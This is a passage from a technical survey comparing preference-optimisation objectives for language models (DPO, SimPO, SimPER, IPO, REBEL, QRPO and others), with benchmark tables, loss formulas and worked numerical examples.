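Public benchmarks compare finished reward models whose training differs in many ways. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,097 tasks, each with four responses in different styles. Each response has a prompt that it suits best. In one task, the prompts include requests for a precise legal definition of armed robbery and for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. The pair test compares the matching response with each of the other three, and the best-of-N test requires the reward model to rank it first of the four.

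| Model | Type of reward | Pairs | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Explicit | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | Explicit | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | Implicit | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Random guessing | | 50.0% | 25.0% |

The Skywork model scores well above the DPO-trained Tulu model, but its explicit reward may not be the reason. The models also differ in base model (Qwen3 for Skywork, Llama 3.1 for Tulu), training team and preference data, any of which could affect the scores.

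The two Tulu models make a closer comparison because they share a base model. The explicit reward model leads by about 7 points on pairs and 8 on best-of-N, which is consistent with the controlled studies. However, the two may still differ in preference pairs, starting checkpoint or tuning, which a controlled comparison would hold fixed.

The benchmark also tests whether a reward depends on the style the prompt requests, which ordinary preference data may hardly teach. A reward that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses the same way for every prompt. Since each response is the right answer to one prompt, that reward would score exactly 50% on pairs and 25% on best-of-N. The DPO-trained Tulu model scores not far above these figures, so its log-ratio seems to depend only weakly on the requested style.

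By comparison, a score calculated from the ordinary likelihoods of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using Li and colleagues' formula reached 61.3% on pairs. DPO's log-ratio is therefore not always a better guide than likelihood, although the models and training data also differed.

### Reward estimates for single tokens

The log-ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens, so a DPO-trained model also provides a score for each token:

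token score = β × [log-probability under the policy − log-probability under the reference model]

Unlike an explicit reward model's single number, token scores could show which words made a response good or bad without anyone labelling the words.

*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses these scores as token rewards, assuming that a response's reward is the sum of its token rewards. The scores do sum to the response's reward, apart from a constant for the prompt, but an individual score is not exactly that token's reward, because a token can also score highly by leading to a good continuation. That may be an advantage when choosing which tokens to train on.

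Direct evidence that these scores identify the right tokens is limited. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO and altered a summary so that it gave the wrong job title and salary. The token scores identified the false details and stayed similar elsewhere. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a less favourable example, in which DPO's scores were imprecise and a modified version of DPO gave more credit to critical words such as "descending order". Both papers' results here are individual examples, so they can't show how often the scores are right.

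The scores also change during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) compares the sizes of token scores during a training run with those at the end. The rankings moved closer to the final ranking over time, but the 20% of tokens with the largest scores overlapped only partly with the final top 20%. A developer who stopped training at a different point would therefore select some different tokens.

Some methods estimate whether a partial solution will succeed by adding up its token scores. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that training fits only the total for a complete response, so nothing directly trains these partial sums to be accurate.

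### Choosing which tokens to train on

Yang and colleagues use the token scores in a method called selective preference optimisation (SePO). They developed it because some tokens seem to matter much more than others. When GPT-4 assigned rewards to the tokens of preferred responses in an instruction-following dataset, the top 36% of tokens accounted for 80% of the total reward.

SePO works in three steps:

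1. Train a small model with DPO on preference pairs. Yang and colleagues call this the oracle model.
2. Score every token with the oracle's log-ratio. Keep the 30% with the highest scores in each preferred response and the 30% with the lowest scores in each rejected response.
3. Train the main policy to give the selected preferred tokens a higher average log-likelihood than the selected rejected tokens. This step needs no reference model.

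The oracle can be much smaller than the policy because it only selects tokens. In the main tests, Yang and colleagues used oracles with about 1 billion parameters to train five policies with up to 13 billion. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, SePO had the highest win rate for all five policies, beating the best alternative by 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 10% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the consistent lead across policies is stronger evidence than any single result.

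SePO had the best score in only 40% of comparisons in mathematics and coding, compared with 70% in general assistance and question answering. Yang and colleagues suggest that training on scattered tokens breaks up the chain of reasoning in a solution.

The best evidence that the token scores contain useful information comes from experiments with weaker oracles, since the oracle's quality would not matter if the choice of tokens made no difference. When the policy was Pythia 6.9B, its length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate was about 15% with a 1.4-billion-parameter oracle but about 6% with a 70-million-parameter one, barely above the policy's original 5%. Limiting the oracle's training data also hurt. TinyLlama ended up worse than before preference training when the oracle was trained on less than 40% of the pairs, and Llama 2 13B did when the oracle was trained on less than 70%.

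These experiments are a less demanding test of the log-ratio than the held-out tests. In the main results, the oracle scored tokens in the same UltraFeedback responses it was trained on, so it did not have to generalise to new wording.

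## Training comparisons: objectives that treat likelihood as the reward

A preference loss can treat the log-ratio as the reward, or it can use the response's summed or average log-likelihood, which requires no reference model. All of these objectives train on labelled pairs and push the preferred response's score above the rejected one's. Researchers compare them by training a policy with each one and judging the responses it generates.

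### The losses side by side

In the table below, w marks the preferred response and l the rejected one. S is the summed log-likelihood, A the average log-likelihood, D the log-ratio and n the number of tokens. The developer chooses the constants β, γ, δ and λ. Most of these losses appear in Meng and colleagues' comparison. *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* (Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2024) derived the length-averaged version of DPO, and *SimPER* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the last method in the table.

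| Method | Reward | Loss for one pair | Comparison term in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Log-ratio | −log σ(β(D_w − D_l)) | 0.40 |
| SLiC-HF (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) | Sum | max(0, δ − S_w + S_l) − λS_w | 81 |
| CPO (Contrastive Preference Optimization) | Sum | −log σ(β(S_w − S_l)) − λS_w | 8.0 |
| RRHF (Rank Responses to align Human Feedback) | Average | max(0, A_l − A_w) − λS_w | 0 |
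| ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) | Log-odds of exp(A) | −A_w − λ log σ(log-odds of w − log-odds of l) | 0.55 |
| SimPO | Average | −log σ(β(A_w − A_l) − γ) | 0.74 |
| Length-averaged DPO | Log-ratio per token | −log σ(β(D_w/n_w − D_l/n_l)) | 0.63 |
| SimPER | exp(A) | exp(A_l) − exp(A_w) | −0.07 |

The last column uses the earlier pair of a 200-token preferred response and a 100-token rejected one. Their log-probabilities sum to −200 and −120 and average −1.0 and −1.2 per token, and their log-ratios are +5 and −2. Beta is 0.1 for DPO and CPO, 2 for SimPO and 3 for length-averaged DPO. The other constants are γ = 0.5, δ = 1 and, for ORPO, λ = 1. The column omits the terms that depend only on the preferred response.

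For SimPO, the two rewards are 2 × −1.0 = −2.0 and 2 × −1.2 = −2.4. Subtracting the margin of 0.5 from their gap of 0.4 gives −0.1 as the argument of the logistic function, so the loss is 0.74. Without the margin, the loss would be 0.51.

The losses have different scales, but the example shows how much the choice of reward matters. Under the two losses based on the sum, the pair is badly misordered because the preferred response scores 80 nats lower. RRHF uses the average, which already ranks the preferred response higher, so its comparison term is zero.

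### What the other terms do

SLiC-HF, CPO, RRHF and ORPO each include a supervised term, −λS_w or −A_w, which trains the policy to reproduce the preferred response. The term discourages the policy from widening the gap by making both responses less likely, but it can lower performance on some benchmarks. When Meng and colleagues added such a term to SimPO on a Llama 3 8B model, accuracy on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K rose from 55.7% to 64.1%, while the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell from 53.7% to 41.4%.

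The constants δ and γ set the margin by which the preferred response must lead the rejected one. SLiC-HF's margin applies to the whole response, while SimPO's is γ/β per token. In the example, this is 0.25 nats, so the preferred response's typical token must be about 28% more probable than the rejected one's. Once a pair reaches the margin, SLiC-HF's comparison term is zero and stops affecting the policy, but SimPO's logistic loss continues to widen the gap, with an effect that shrinks as the gap grows.

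Meng and colleagues rearrange the DPO loss to show that its reference model also acts as a margin. The rearranged loss is the summed-likelihood loss with a separate margin for each pair, equal to beta times the reference model's gap. In the example, that margin is 0.1 × (−205 + 118) = −8.7. The policy's gap, also scaled by beta, is 0.1 × −80 = −8.0, which exceeds the margin by 0.7. DPO therefore allows a long preferred response to have a much lower sum than the rejected one, as long as the reference model also gave it a much lower sum, whereas CPO does not adjust for the reference model's sums.

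ORPO and SimPER both start from p = exp(A), the geometric mean of the token probabilities and the inverse of the perplexity. The preferred response has p = 0.37 and the rejected one has p = 0.30. ORPO converts p into odds, p / (1 − p). The log-odds are almost the same as the average log-likelihood A for improbable responses and much higher for very predictable ones.

SimPER uses exp(A) directly as the reward and has no constants to tune. Its gradient for each response is the gradient of A, the average log-likelihood, multiplied by exp(A). A rejected response with A = −4 gets a weight of only 0.02, so it contributes little to training. SimPO gives the two responses in a pair equal weight, however improbable the rejected one has become. Xiao and colleagues argue that SimPER's weighting stops rejected responses from dominating training.

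Without a reference model, nothing in SimPO's loss limits how far the policy can drift. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that developers can never train SimPO to convergence for this reason. To limit drift, Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate, varied data and language models' ability to learn from new data without forgetting what they already know. A reference model may not firmly limit drift either. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, analyse a simplified model with two responses and find that DPO's gap also grows indefinitely, though ever more slowly, if the labels never conflict.

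Xu and colleagues propose label smoothing as a remedy, which means training as if a small share ε of the labels were reversed. The gap between the two average log-likelihoods then stops growing at log((1 − ε) / ε) / β, plus any margin. With an ε of 0.05 and SimPO's usual β of 2, this limit would be about 1.5 nats per token. Their experiments used a β of 0.1, which raises the limit to about 29. Normal training is unlikely to come near that, so the competitive scores they report are weak evidence that the limit itself helps.

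### SimPO's comparison from 2024

Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with eight other objectives in four settings. In the two "Base" settings, they first trained a pretrained Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B model on example conversations, then applied each objective to UltraFeedback. In the two "Instruct" settings, they started from the developers' released chat models and used pairs of responses that those models had generated. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 prompts and uses GPT-4 Turbo as both opponent and judge.

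| Objective | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 Base | Llama 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 26.0% |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9% | 24.1% | 12.3% | 26.9% |
| CPO | 9.8% | 23.8% | 10.8% | 28.9% |
| RRHF | 11.6% | 25.3% | 12.1% | 31.3% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 24.5% | 12.2% | 28.5% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |

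SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard, it led by as much as 7.5 points, with Llama 3 Base, but its smallest lead, 1.2 points with Llama 3 Instruct, was within the margin of error. Training with SimPO also took about 20% less time and used about 10% less memory than a standard implementation of DPO.

RRHF also uses average log-likelihood as the reward but scored 7 to 13 points lower than SimPO, so that choice can't fully explain SimPO's results. RRHF's ranking loss has no margin and is zero once a pair is in the right order, and RRHF adds a supervised term. Any of these differences could account for the gap.

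When Meng and colleagues relabelled the Llama 3 Instruct pairs with a stronger reward model, SimPO's length-adjusted win rate rose to 53.7% and DPO's to 48.2%. DPO gained 7.9 points from the new labels, more than switching from DPO to SimPO gained with the old ones. Without the adjustment for length, the new labels closed the gap between the methods, and both won 47.5% of comparisons.

A model can also reach a high win rate while getting worse at other tasks. The table shows Meng and colleagues' results for SimPO at different learning rates on the relabelled data. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

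| Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| Learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

The model with the best chat score had lost 21 points in mathematics. By contrast, SimPO raised Gemma 2 9B's AlpacaEval 2 score from 51.1% to 72.4%, compared with 67.8% for DPO, and left its mathematics and knowledge scores almost unchanged. The SimPO-trained model also rose from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, so at least some of the improvement appeared in human judgments as well as in a judge model's scores.

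### Which parts of SimPO matter

Meng and colleagues also removed SimPO's two main features one at a time and added each to DPO. The scores are again length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Objective | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO without the margin | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO without division by length | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
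| DPO with a margin | 15.2% | 23.0% |
| DPO with division by length | 21.0% | 21.7% |

Removing the division by length lowered SimPO's scores the most, by 9.6 and 13.0 points. The resulting models wrote long, repetitive text, which fits the earlier warning about inflating the probabilities of long sequences. In the example pair, the preferred response's average log-likelihood would have to rise from −1.0 to −0.6 for its sum to equal the rejected response's. A policy that learns to raise these averages across many pairs makes long text more predictable in general. On held-out data, the rank correlation between average log-likelihood and response length was 0.82 without the division and 0.34 with it.

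The scale of the reward might also have contributed, because sums are hundreds of times larger than averages and need a much smaller beta. However, Meng and colleagues searched betas from 0.01 to 0.1 for CPO, which also uses sums, and it scored only 9.8% and 23.8%. A better beta would probably not have closed the gap.

Dividing by length brought DPO almost level with SimPO on Mistral Base, where preferred responses in the dataset tend to be longer. This suggests that SimPO's lead there came mostly from handling length better. In the Instruct setting, where preferred and rejected responses have similar lengths, the division lowered DPO's score by 5.1 points. Meng and colleagues suggest that DPO benefits less because its reference model already offsets some of the effect of length.

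Grinsztajn and colleagues offer a theoretical basis for dividing the log-ratio by length. They begin by raising the reference model's probability for each response to the power 1/n and rescaling the results to add up to 1. They then find the optimal policy for the usual objective with this new distribution as the reference, and finally reverse the length adjustment. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β × log-ratio / n + a constant for the prompt

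The constant cancels between two responses to the same prompt, which leaves the loss in the first table. The derivation is exact, but the objective is unusual because it maximises the average reward over the length-adjusted distribution, and a language model does not generate text from that distribution.

To test the loss, they trained Llama 2 7B on the TL;DR summaries and scored its output with a reward model that was right on about 72% of validation pairs. They also tested IPO (Identity Preference Optimization), which pulls the gap between two log-ratios towards a fixed target. DPO worked best with a beta of 0.1, and its averaged version with a beta of 3. The summaries were a few dozen tokens long, so a beta about 30 times larger roughly restores the scale that averaging over tokens removes.

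During the first one and a half passes through the data, the averaged versions of DPO and IPO earned higher rewards than the originals at the same summary length. Later in training, all four methods began to exploit the reward model, the averaged versions more than the originals, and some summaries ended in long runs of punctuation.

### SimPER's results

Xiao and colleagues tested SimPER in the same four settings. Its length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 22.4% and 37.8% for Mistral Base and Instruct, and 25.2% and 48.5% for Llama 3 Base and Instruct. It beat SimPO by 0.9 to 5.7 points, even though it has no constants to tune. On GSM8K, the Llama 3 Base model scored 51.0% with SimPER, 38.7% with DPO and 31.5% with SimPO.

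These results don't independently confirm that SimPO beats DPO. The AlpacaEval 2 scores for both methods match Meng and colleagues' figures to the decimal, so they appear to come from the same runs.

Dividing by length and leaving out the reference model both seemed to help SimPER. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, removing the division lowered Mistral's score from 53.6% to 40.6% and Llama 3's from 62.6% to 46.9%. Adding a reference model instead lowered them to 43.6% and 50.8%. The effects were smaller on most other benchmarks, and a few scores improved.

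Xiao and colleagues also argue that SimPER approximately minimises the total variation distance between the policy and the distribution of preferred responses. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. But their proof leaves out the division by length, so it applies to a version of the loss that performed worse in their tests.

### Comparisons with more equal tuning

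Differences between objectives can come from tuning. Meng and colleagues tuned every method, but they tried twelve combinations of beta and margin for SimPO and only three betas for DPO, the lowest being 0.01. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) trained with eight objectives, starting each from the same supervised model, and tried at least six betas for each. The best betas for DPO were 0.003 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 with Mistral 7B. Meng and colleagues may therefore have underestimated DPO by not trying lower betas, although the best beta also depends on the learning rate.

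The table shows Gorbatovski and colleagues' win rates for summaries by Llama 3.2 3B and for Arena-Hard answers by Llama 3.1 8B.

| Objective | Summaries | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 91.2% | 19.0% |
| IPO | 91.4% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | 91.6% | 21.5% |
| ORPO | 90.2% | 20.9% |
| Four pointwise objectives | 87.2–92.6% | 13.5–17.3% |

The Arena-Hard scores have margins of error of about 2 points, so the top four are hard to rank. SimPO may have been at a slight disadvantage because it was tested with only one learning rate on this model. With Mistral 7B, SimPO scored best on Arena-Hard and IPO scored best on the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2.

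Pairwise and pointwise objectives differed more clearly. A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores, while a pointwise loss separately pushes the preferred response's score up and the rejected one's down. On Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, every pairwise objective beat every pointwise one on both chat benchmarks. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the differences were small or inconsistent.

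Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity on changing the average score for each prompt. This fits the earlier point that preference data determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, since that constant cancels out in a pairwise loss but a pointwise loss trains the model to fit it.

Their results also help explain ORPO's low scores in Meng and colleagues' comparison. When training started from a Llama 3.1 8B model that had already undergone supervised training, ORPO scored 13.4% on AlpacaEval 2 with its usual supervised term and 24.1% with only the comparison term, similar to DPO's 23.4%. Meng and colleagues also started ORPO from a supervised model and kept the supervised term. The drop of about 11 points in ORPO's score with the supervised term is close to the 12 points SimPO lost when they added such a term to it.

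The reference model seemed most useful when the starting model had little supervised training. With 1 to 5% of the usual supervised data, DPO and IPO did better than the other objectives. All methods came close to their full performance with about 10% of the data.

Other comparisons also found small differences between DPO and SimPO:

- *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model on pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred response and a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. After a search over SimPO's constants, SimPO raised the average score on 11 benchmarks by 5.2 points, about 1 point less than DPO did.
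- Gu and colleagues used both methods as baselines for five combinations of large and small models. SimPO led in all five, but only by 0.4 to 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2.
- In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), SimPO scored 6.62 and DPO 6.45 with Llama 3.2 3B, averaged over eight types of task. With SmolLM 3B, SimPO scored 4.59 and DPO 4.70, both below the 4.84 of the original model. ORPO fell to 2.12 on the Llama model, from 6.33 before training.

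SimPO remains attractive because it needs less compute than DPO and usually performs about as well. Raheja and Pochhi recommend it as the default for most developers, but the later comparisons don't support their claim that it consistently outperforms DPO. Its two constants also need careful tuning. The margin per token, γ/β, ranged from 0.12 to 0.8 nats across Meng and colleagues' four settings. *ξ-DPO* (2026) analyses why these constants are hard to set and replaces them with one that developers can calculate from the distribution of reward gaps before training.

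### Learning from a teacher's likelihoods

A high win rate shows that an objective trains a policy well, but the policy's likelihoods may not have measured quality before training. In every method above, the information about quality comes from the labels, and the loss changes the likelihoods to fit them. SimPO could work even if the starting model's average log-likelihoods ranked the pairs at random, as they nearly do on some preference datasets.

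Gu and colleagues' experiment is a more direct test, because the likelihoods themselves provide the training signal. They used a large "teacher" model, Gemma 2 9B, to train a smaller "student", Gemma 2 2B. For each prompt:

1. The student writes four responses.
2. The teacher and the student each score every response by its average log-likelihood.
3. Each model's scores define a probability for each of the 24 possible rankings.
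4. Training moves the student's distribution over rankings towards the teacher's.

The third step uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two responses. It fills the first place with a probability proportional to exp(β × reward), then fills the second place from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. Suppose there are only three responses, with rewards (average log-likelihoods) of −1.0, −1.2 and −1.5. With the β of 10 that Gu and colleagues used, the ranking in that order has a probability of 83%. Swapping the top two gives a ranking with a probability of 12%, and swapping the bottom two gives one with 4%. The student therefore learns how large the teacher's preferences are as well as their order.

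RRHF used average log-likelihood to rank responses in 2023, and SimPO explicitly used it as the reward in 2024. Both methods adjust a model's likelihoods to match existing labels. Gu and colleagues instead use the teacher's likelihoods, unadjusted, in place of labels. That use is new, but it is narrower than their claim to be the first to demonstrate that average log-likelihood can serve directly as a reward.

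The teacher's likelihoods alone were a weak signal. The next table gives the student's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. The "single ranking" version trains the student only on the teacher's most likely ranking.

| Training signal | Single ranking | Distribution over rankings |
|---|---|---|
| None (original student) | 39.5% | 39.5% |
| Teacher's average log-likelihood | 40.4% | 41.6% |
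| Mixed with multiple-choice answers | 46.1% | 49.6% |

With raw likelihoods, the student gained at most 2.1 points, not much more than the benchmark's sampling error. It gained another 8.0 points from the multiple-choice correction described earlier. The researchers showed the teacher all four responses, labelled with letters, and used the probability it gave each letter as a score. This score, like the probability of "Yes" in Razin and colleagues' tests, is the likelihood of a verdict, not of the response itself.

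Gu and colleagues suggest that developers who can accept slightly lower performance could use only the multiple-choice answers and skip the likelihood calculation. DPO and SimPO reached 43.8% and 44.9% when trained on pairs labelled with the same multiple-choice scores. Both did better than training on the full distribution over rankings built from raw likelihoods, so the source of the scores mattered more than the extra detail in the distribution.

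The small gain from raw likelihoods is consistent with the weak correlations between likelihood and quality among responses to the same prompt. The gain may also be small because the teacher and student, which belong to the same model family, already ranked the responses similarly by likelihood, leaving the student little to learn. Testing how often the teacher's average log-likelihood agrees with human judgments would help separate these explanations, but Gu and colleagues report such a test only for the alternatives to average log-likelihood.

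Those results suggest that agreement with people is what matters. On about 2,500 pairs with human judgements, the multiple-choice scores had 68.2% agreement with people. Asking the teacher whether each response was correct gave 67.8% agreement when it could see the other responses and 61.3% when it could not. Students trained with these signals, each mixed with the likelihoods, had win rates of 49.6% for the multiple-choice scores, 48.6% for the correctness judgements made with the other responses visible, and 44.1% for those made without them.

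## Training comparisons: objectives that fit likelihoods to reward values

A preference pair records which response is better, but not by how much. If a reward model, test suite or rating scale has also scored the responses, training can use the size of the difference. Under the optimal-policy formula, the gap between two responses' log-ratios should equal the gap between their rewards divided by beta. Several objectives train the policy towards a gap of a specific size, instead of only pushing the preferred response's log-ratio further above the other's.

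### What a pairwise label leaves out

Suppose two summaries of a post have rewards of 3.2 and 3.0, and two answers to a medical question have rewards of 3.0 and −1.0 because the worse one recommends a dangerous dose. The dataset records each pair only as a preferred and a rejected response. At the start of training, DPO has a loss of 0.69 on both pairs and gives them the same weight in the gradient, even though the reward gap is 0.2 for the summaries and 4.0 for the medical answers.

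Repeated labels would reveal the difference, because under the Bradley-Terry model judges would pick the better summary 55% of the time and the better medical answer 98% of the time. But many datasets have only one label per pair, which makes every preference look unanimous. *Explicit Preference Optimization* points out that if each prompt has one pair and one label, nothing in the DPO loss stops the gap from growing, so the policies that minimise the loss do not depend on the reference model, whatever the value of beta. In practice, early stopping and similar limits on training keep the policy near its starting point.

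Information about the size of a preference is often available. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) note in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* that the annotators for Llama 2 graded preferences from "significantly better" to "negligibly better", and that classifiers and code tests produce scores directly.

### A fixed gap and a variable offset

IPO gives the gap a finite target. As before, D is a response's log-ratio, w marks the preferred response and l the rejected one. The loss for one pair is

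(D_w − D_l − 1/(2β))²

With a beta of 0.1, IPO's target for the gap between the two log-ratios is 5 nats. In the earlier example, the log-ratios of +5 and −2 are 7 nats apart, so IPO would narrow the gap while DPO would keep widening it. The target prevents the gap from growing without limit, but it is the same for the two summaries as for the two medical answers.

IPO can still learn graded preferences if the data compare many responses to the same prompt. It optimises the usual KL-penalised objective, where the reward is the probability that people prefer a response to a random one from the reference model. If one response wins 90% of such comparisons and another wins 60%, their log-ratios should differ by 0.3/β, or 3 nats at β = 0.1. The fixed targets from individual wins and losses average out to this value, but only if there is more than one pair per prompt.

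Amini and colleagues instead adjust DPO for each pair. They subtract an offset Δ inside the logistic function:

−log σ(β(D_w − D_l) − Δ), where Δ = α log(score of w − score of l)

An α of 0 gives ordinary DPO, and most of the paper's experiments use an α of 1. With an α of 1, a pair with a score gap of g starts with a gradient weight of g / (1 + g), compared with 0.5 for every pair in DPO. The summaries, 0.2 apart, would have a weight of 0.17, and the medical answers, 4 apart, a weight of 0.80. The offset only changes how strongly each pair affects training. The loss still has no finite target for the likelihood gap, so it keeps falling as that gap widens.

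In their first two experiments, Amini and colleagues trained models at many values of beta and counted how many of the best trade-offs each method produced. A model was a best trade-off if no other model beat it on both reward and KL divergence. For positive film reviews written by GPT-2 Large, offset DPO produced all of the best trade-offs with 5,000 or 10,000 training pairs and 66% with 7,500. For reducing toxic text from the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, it produced all of them with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs. At those sizes, DPO barely reduced toxicity, while offset DPO cut it almost in half. With 10,000 pairs, offset DPO's share fell to 57%, so the extra information seems most useful when pairs are scarce.

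The results for summaries were weaker. Amini and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter GPT-J model using people's ratings on a seven-point scale, then had GPT-4 compare summaries of 100 test posts. Offset DPO won 48 to 62% of comparisons against DPO, depending on the sampling temperature. The standard error is about 5 points, so only the 62% result is clearly above half.

The conversion from scores to offsets also matters. In the film review task, models trained with the logarithm of the score difference as the offset reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4. Models trained with the raw difference needed a KL divergence of about 1 to reach the same reward.

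### Regression on reward differences

REBEL, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the reward difference itself as the target. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, describe one round of it as follows:

1. Draw two responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Score both with the reward function.
3. Train the policy to minimise ((D₁ − D₂)/η − (r₁ − r₂))², where the log-ratios compare the new policy with the one that wrote the responses.
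4. Start the next round with the updated policy as the reference.

The step size η equals 1/β in the usual objective. With a step size of 0.5 and a reward gap of 2, the target log-ratio gap is 1, which means the probability of the better response divided by that of the other becomes 2.7 times what it was before. The loss starts at 4, when the log-ratio gap is 0, falls to 0 when the gap reaches 1, and rises back to 4 if the gap overshoots to 2.

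Sun and colleagues show that many preference losses differ only in two choices: a target for the scaled log-ratio gap, β(D₁ − D₂), and how to measure the gap's distance from that target. One distance is half the squared difference. The other converts the gap and the target into preference probabilities with the logistic function and takes the KL divergence between them. REBEL's loss fits the same pattern, with the current policy as the reference model. The table shows each loss's target log-ratio gap, D₁ − D₂, for the two example pairs, with β = 0.1 and the rewards used as they are.

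| Method | Distance | Target for the scaled gap | Summaries (rewards 0.2 apart) | Medical answers (rewards 4 apart) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | KL | Infinite | No limit | No limit |
| DPO with 10% label smoothing | KL | 2.2 | 22 | 22 |
| IPO | Squared | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| REBEL | Squared | Reward gap | 2 | 40 |
| Reward-aware Preference Optimization, KL version | KL | Reward gap | 2 | 40 |

The KL distance penalizes the same error less when the gaps are large, while the squared distance penalizes it equally. If the target is 2 and the scaled gap is 0, the preference probabilities are 88% and 50%, and the KL distance is 0.33. If the target is 4 and the scaled gap is 2, the probabilities are 98% and 88%, which are closer together, so the KL distance is only 0.07. The squared distance is 2 in both cases. A squared loss therefore puts more weight than a KL loss on getting the size of already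 large gaps right.

The framework also covers responses that the policy generates during training. With these responses and a squared distance, regression on rewards has the same gradient as REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, an established reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others.

### Does the size of the reward help?

To compare these objectives cleanly, Sun and colleagues used the 340-billion-parameter reward model Nemotron-4-340B-RM as a stand-in for human judgement. They used it to label the training data, supply the target rewards and evaluate the results. They started from Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and used 120,000 prompts from real chatbot users. For each prompt, they took the highest-scoring of several responses as the preferred response and a random one as the rejected response. The table gives win rates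 against the starting model on the AlpacaEval prompts.

| Objective | Responses | Source of rewards | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Fixed pairs | Judge (order only) | 71.6% | 82.2% |
| SimPO | Fixed pairs | Judge (order only) | 72.0% | 77.0% |
| Reward-aware, KL | Fixed pairs | Judge | 72.8% | 80.9% |
| Reward-aware, squared | Fixed pairs | Judge | 62.8% | 73.7% |
| Reward-aware, KL | New responses | Judge | 77.9% | 85.5% |
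| Reward-aware, squared | New responses | Judge | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| Reward-aware, KL | New responses | Learned reward model | 58.5% | 52.2% |
| Reward-aware, squared | New responses | Learned reward model | 56.7% | 53.8% |

Training on fixed pairs was the best possible case for using reward values, because the targets were the judge's own scores and contained no error. Even so, the KL version did only about as well as DPO, which used just the order of the responses. The squared version's win rate was about 9 points lower. Using four fixed responses per prompt instead of two made no clear difference.

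Sun and colleagues paired the best of several responses with a random one, which may explain part of this result. This method produces few near-ties, so the labels probably lost less information than they would in a dataset with many.

Generating new responses during training helped more than using the reward values. With four responses per prompt, generating new ones raised the KL version's win rate from 72.3% to 77.9% for the smaller model and from 81.0% to 85.5% for the larger one. Each result for the larger model comes from a single run.

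### Fitting single responses with quantiles

Losses that compare two responses cancel the partition function Z(x), but they leave the absolute level of the log-ratios open. If the target gap is 1, log-ratios of 1 and 0 fit perfectly, and so do −9 and −10, although in the second case both responses have become thousands of times less likely. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, fit each response on its own instead:

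(r(x, y) − β log Z(x) − β × log-ratio)²

Fitting likelihoods to reward values gives every response a target likelihood and doesn't require pairs. If two responses are both excellent, training can raise the likelihood of both, whereas DPO has to lower one relative to the other. However, the loss requires the value of the normalizing constant Z(x), which is difficult to compute.

Matrenok and colleagues observe that Z(x), the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses, depends only on how the rewards of those responses are distributed. Estimating this average by sampling is impractical for typical rewards because rare, very high values dominate it. If the rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.1, a usable estimate would take about e¹⁰⁰ responses, which is more than 10⁴⁰.

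Their method, QRPO, avoids the estimate by replacing each reward with its quantile q, which is the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. Whatever the original rewards look like, the quantile of a random response from the reference model is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, as long as ties are rare. The average then becomes a simple integral:

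Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

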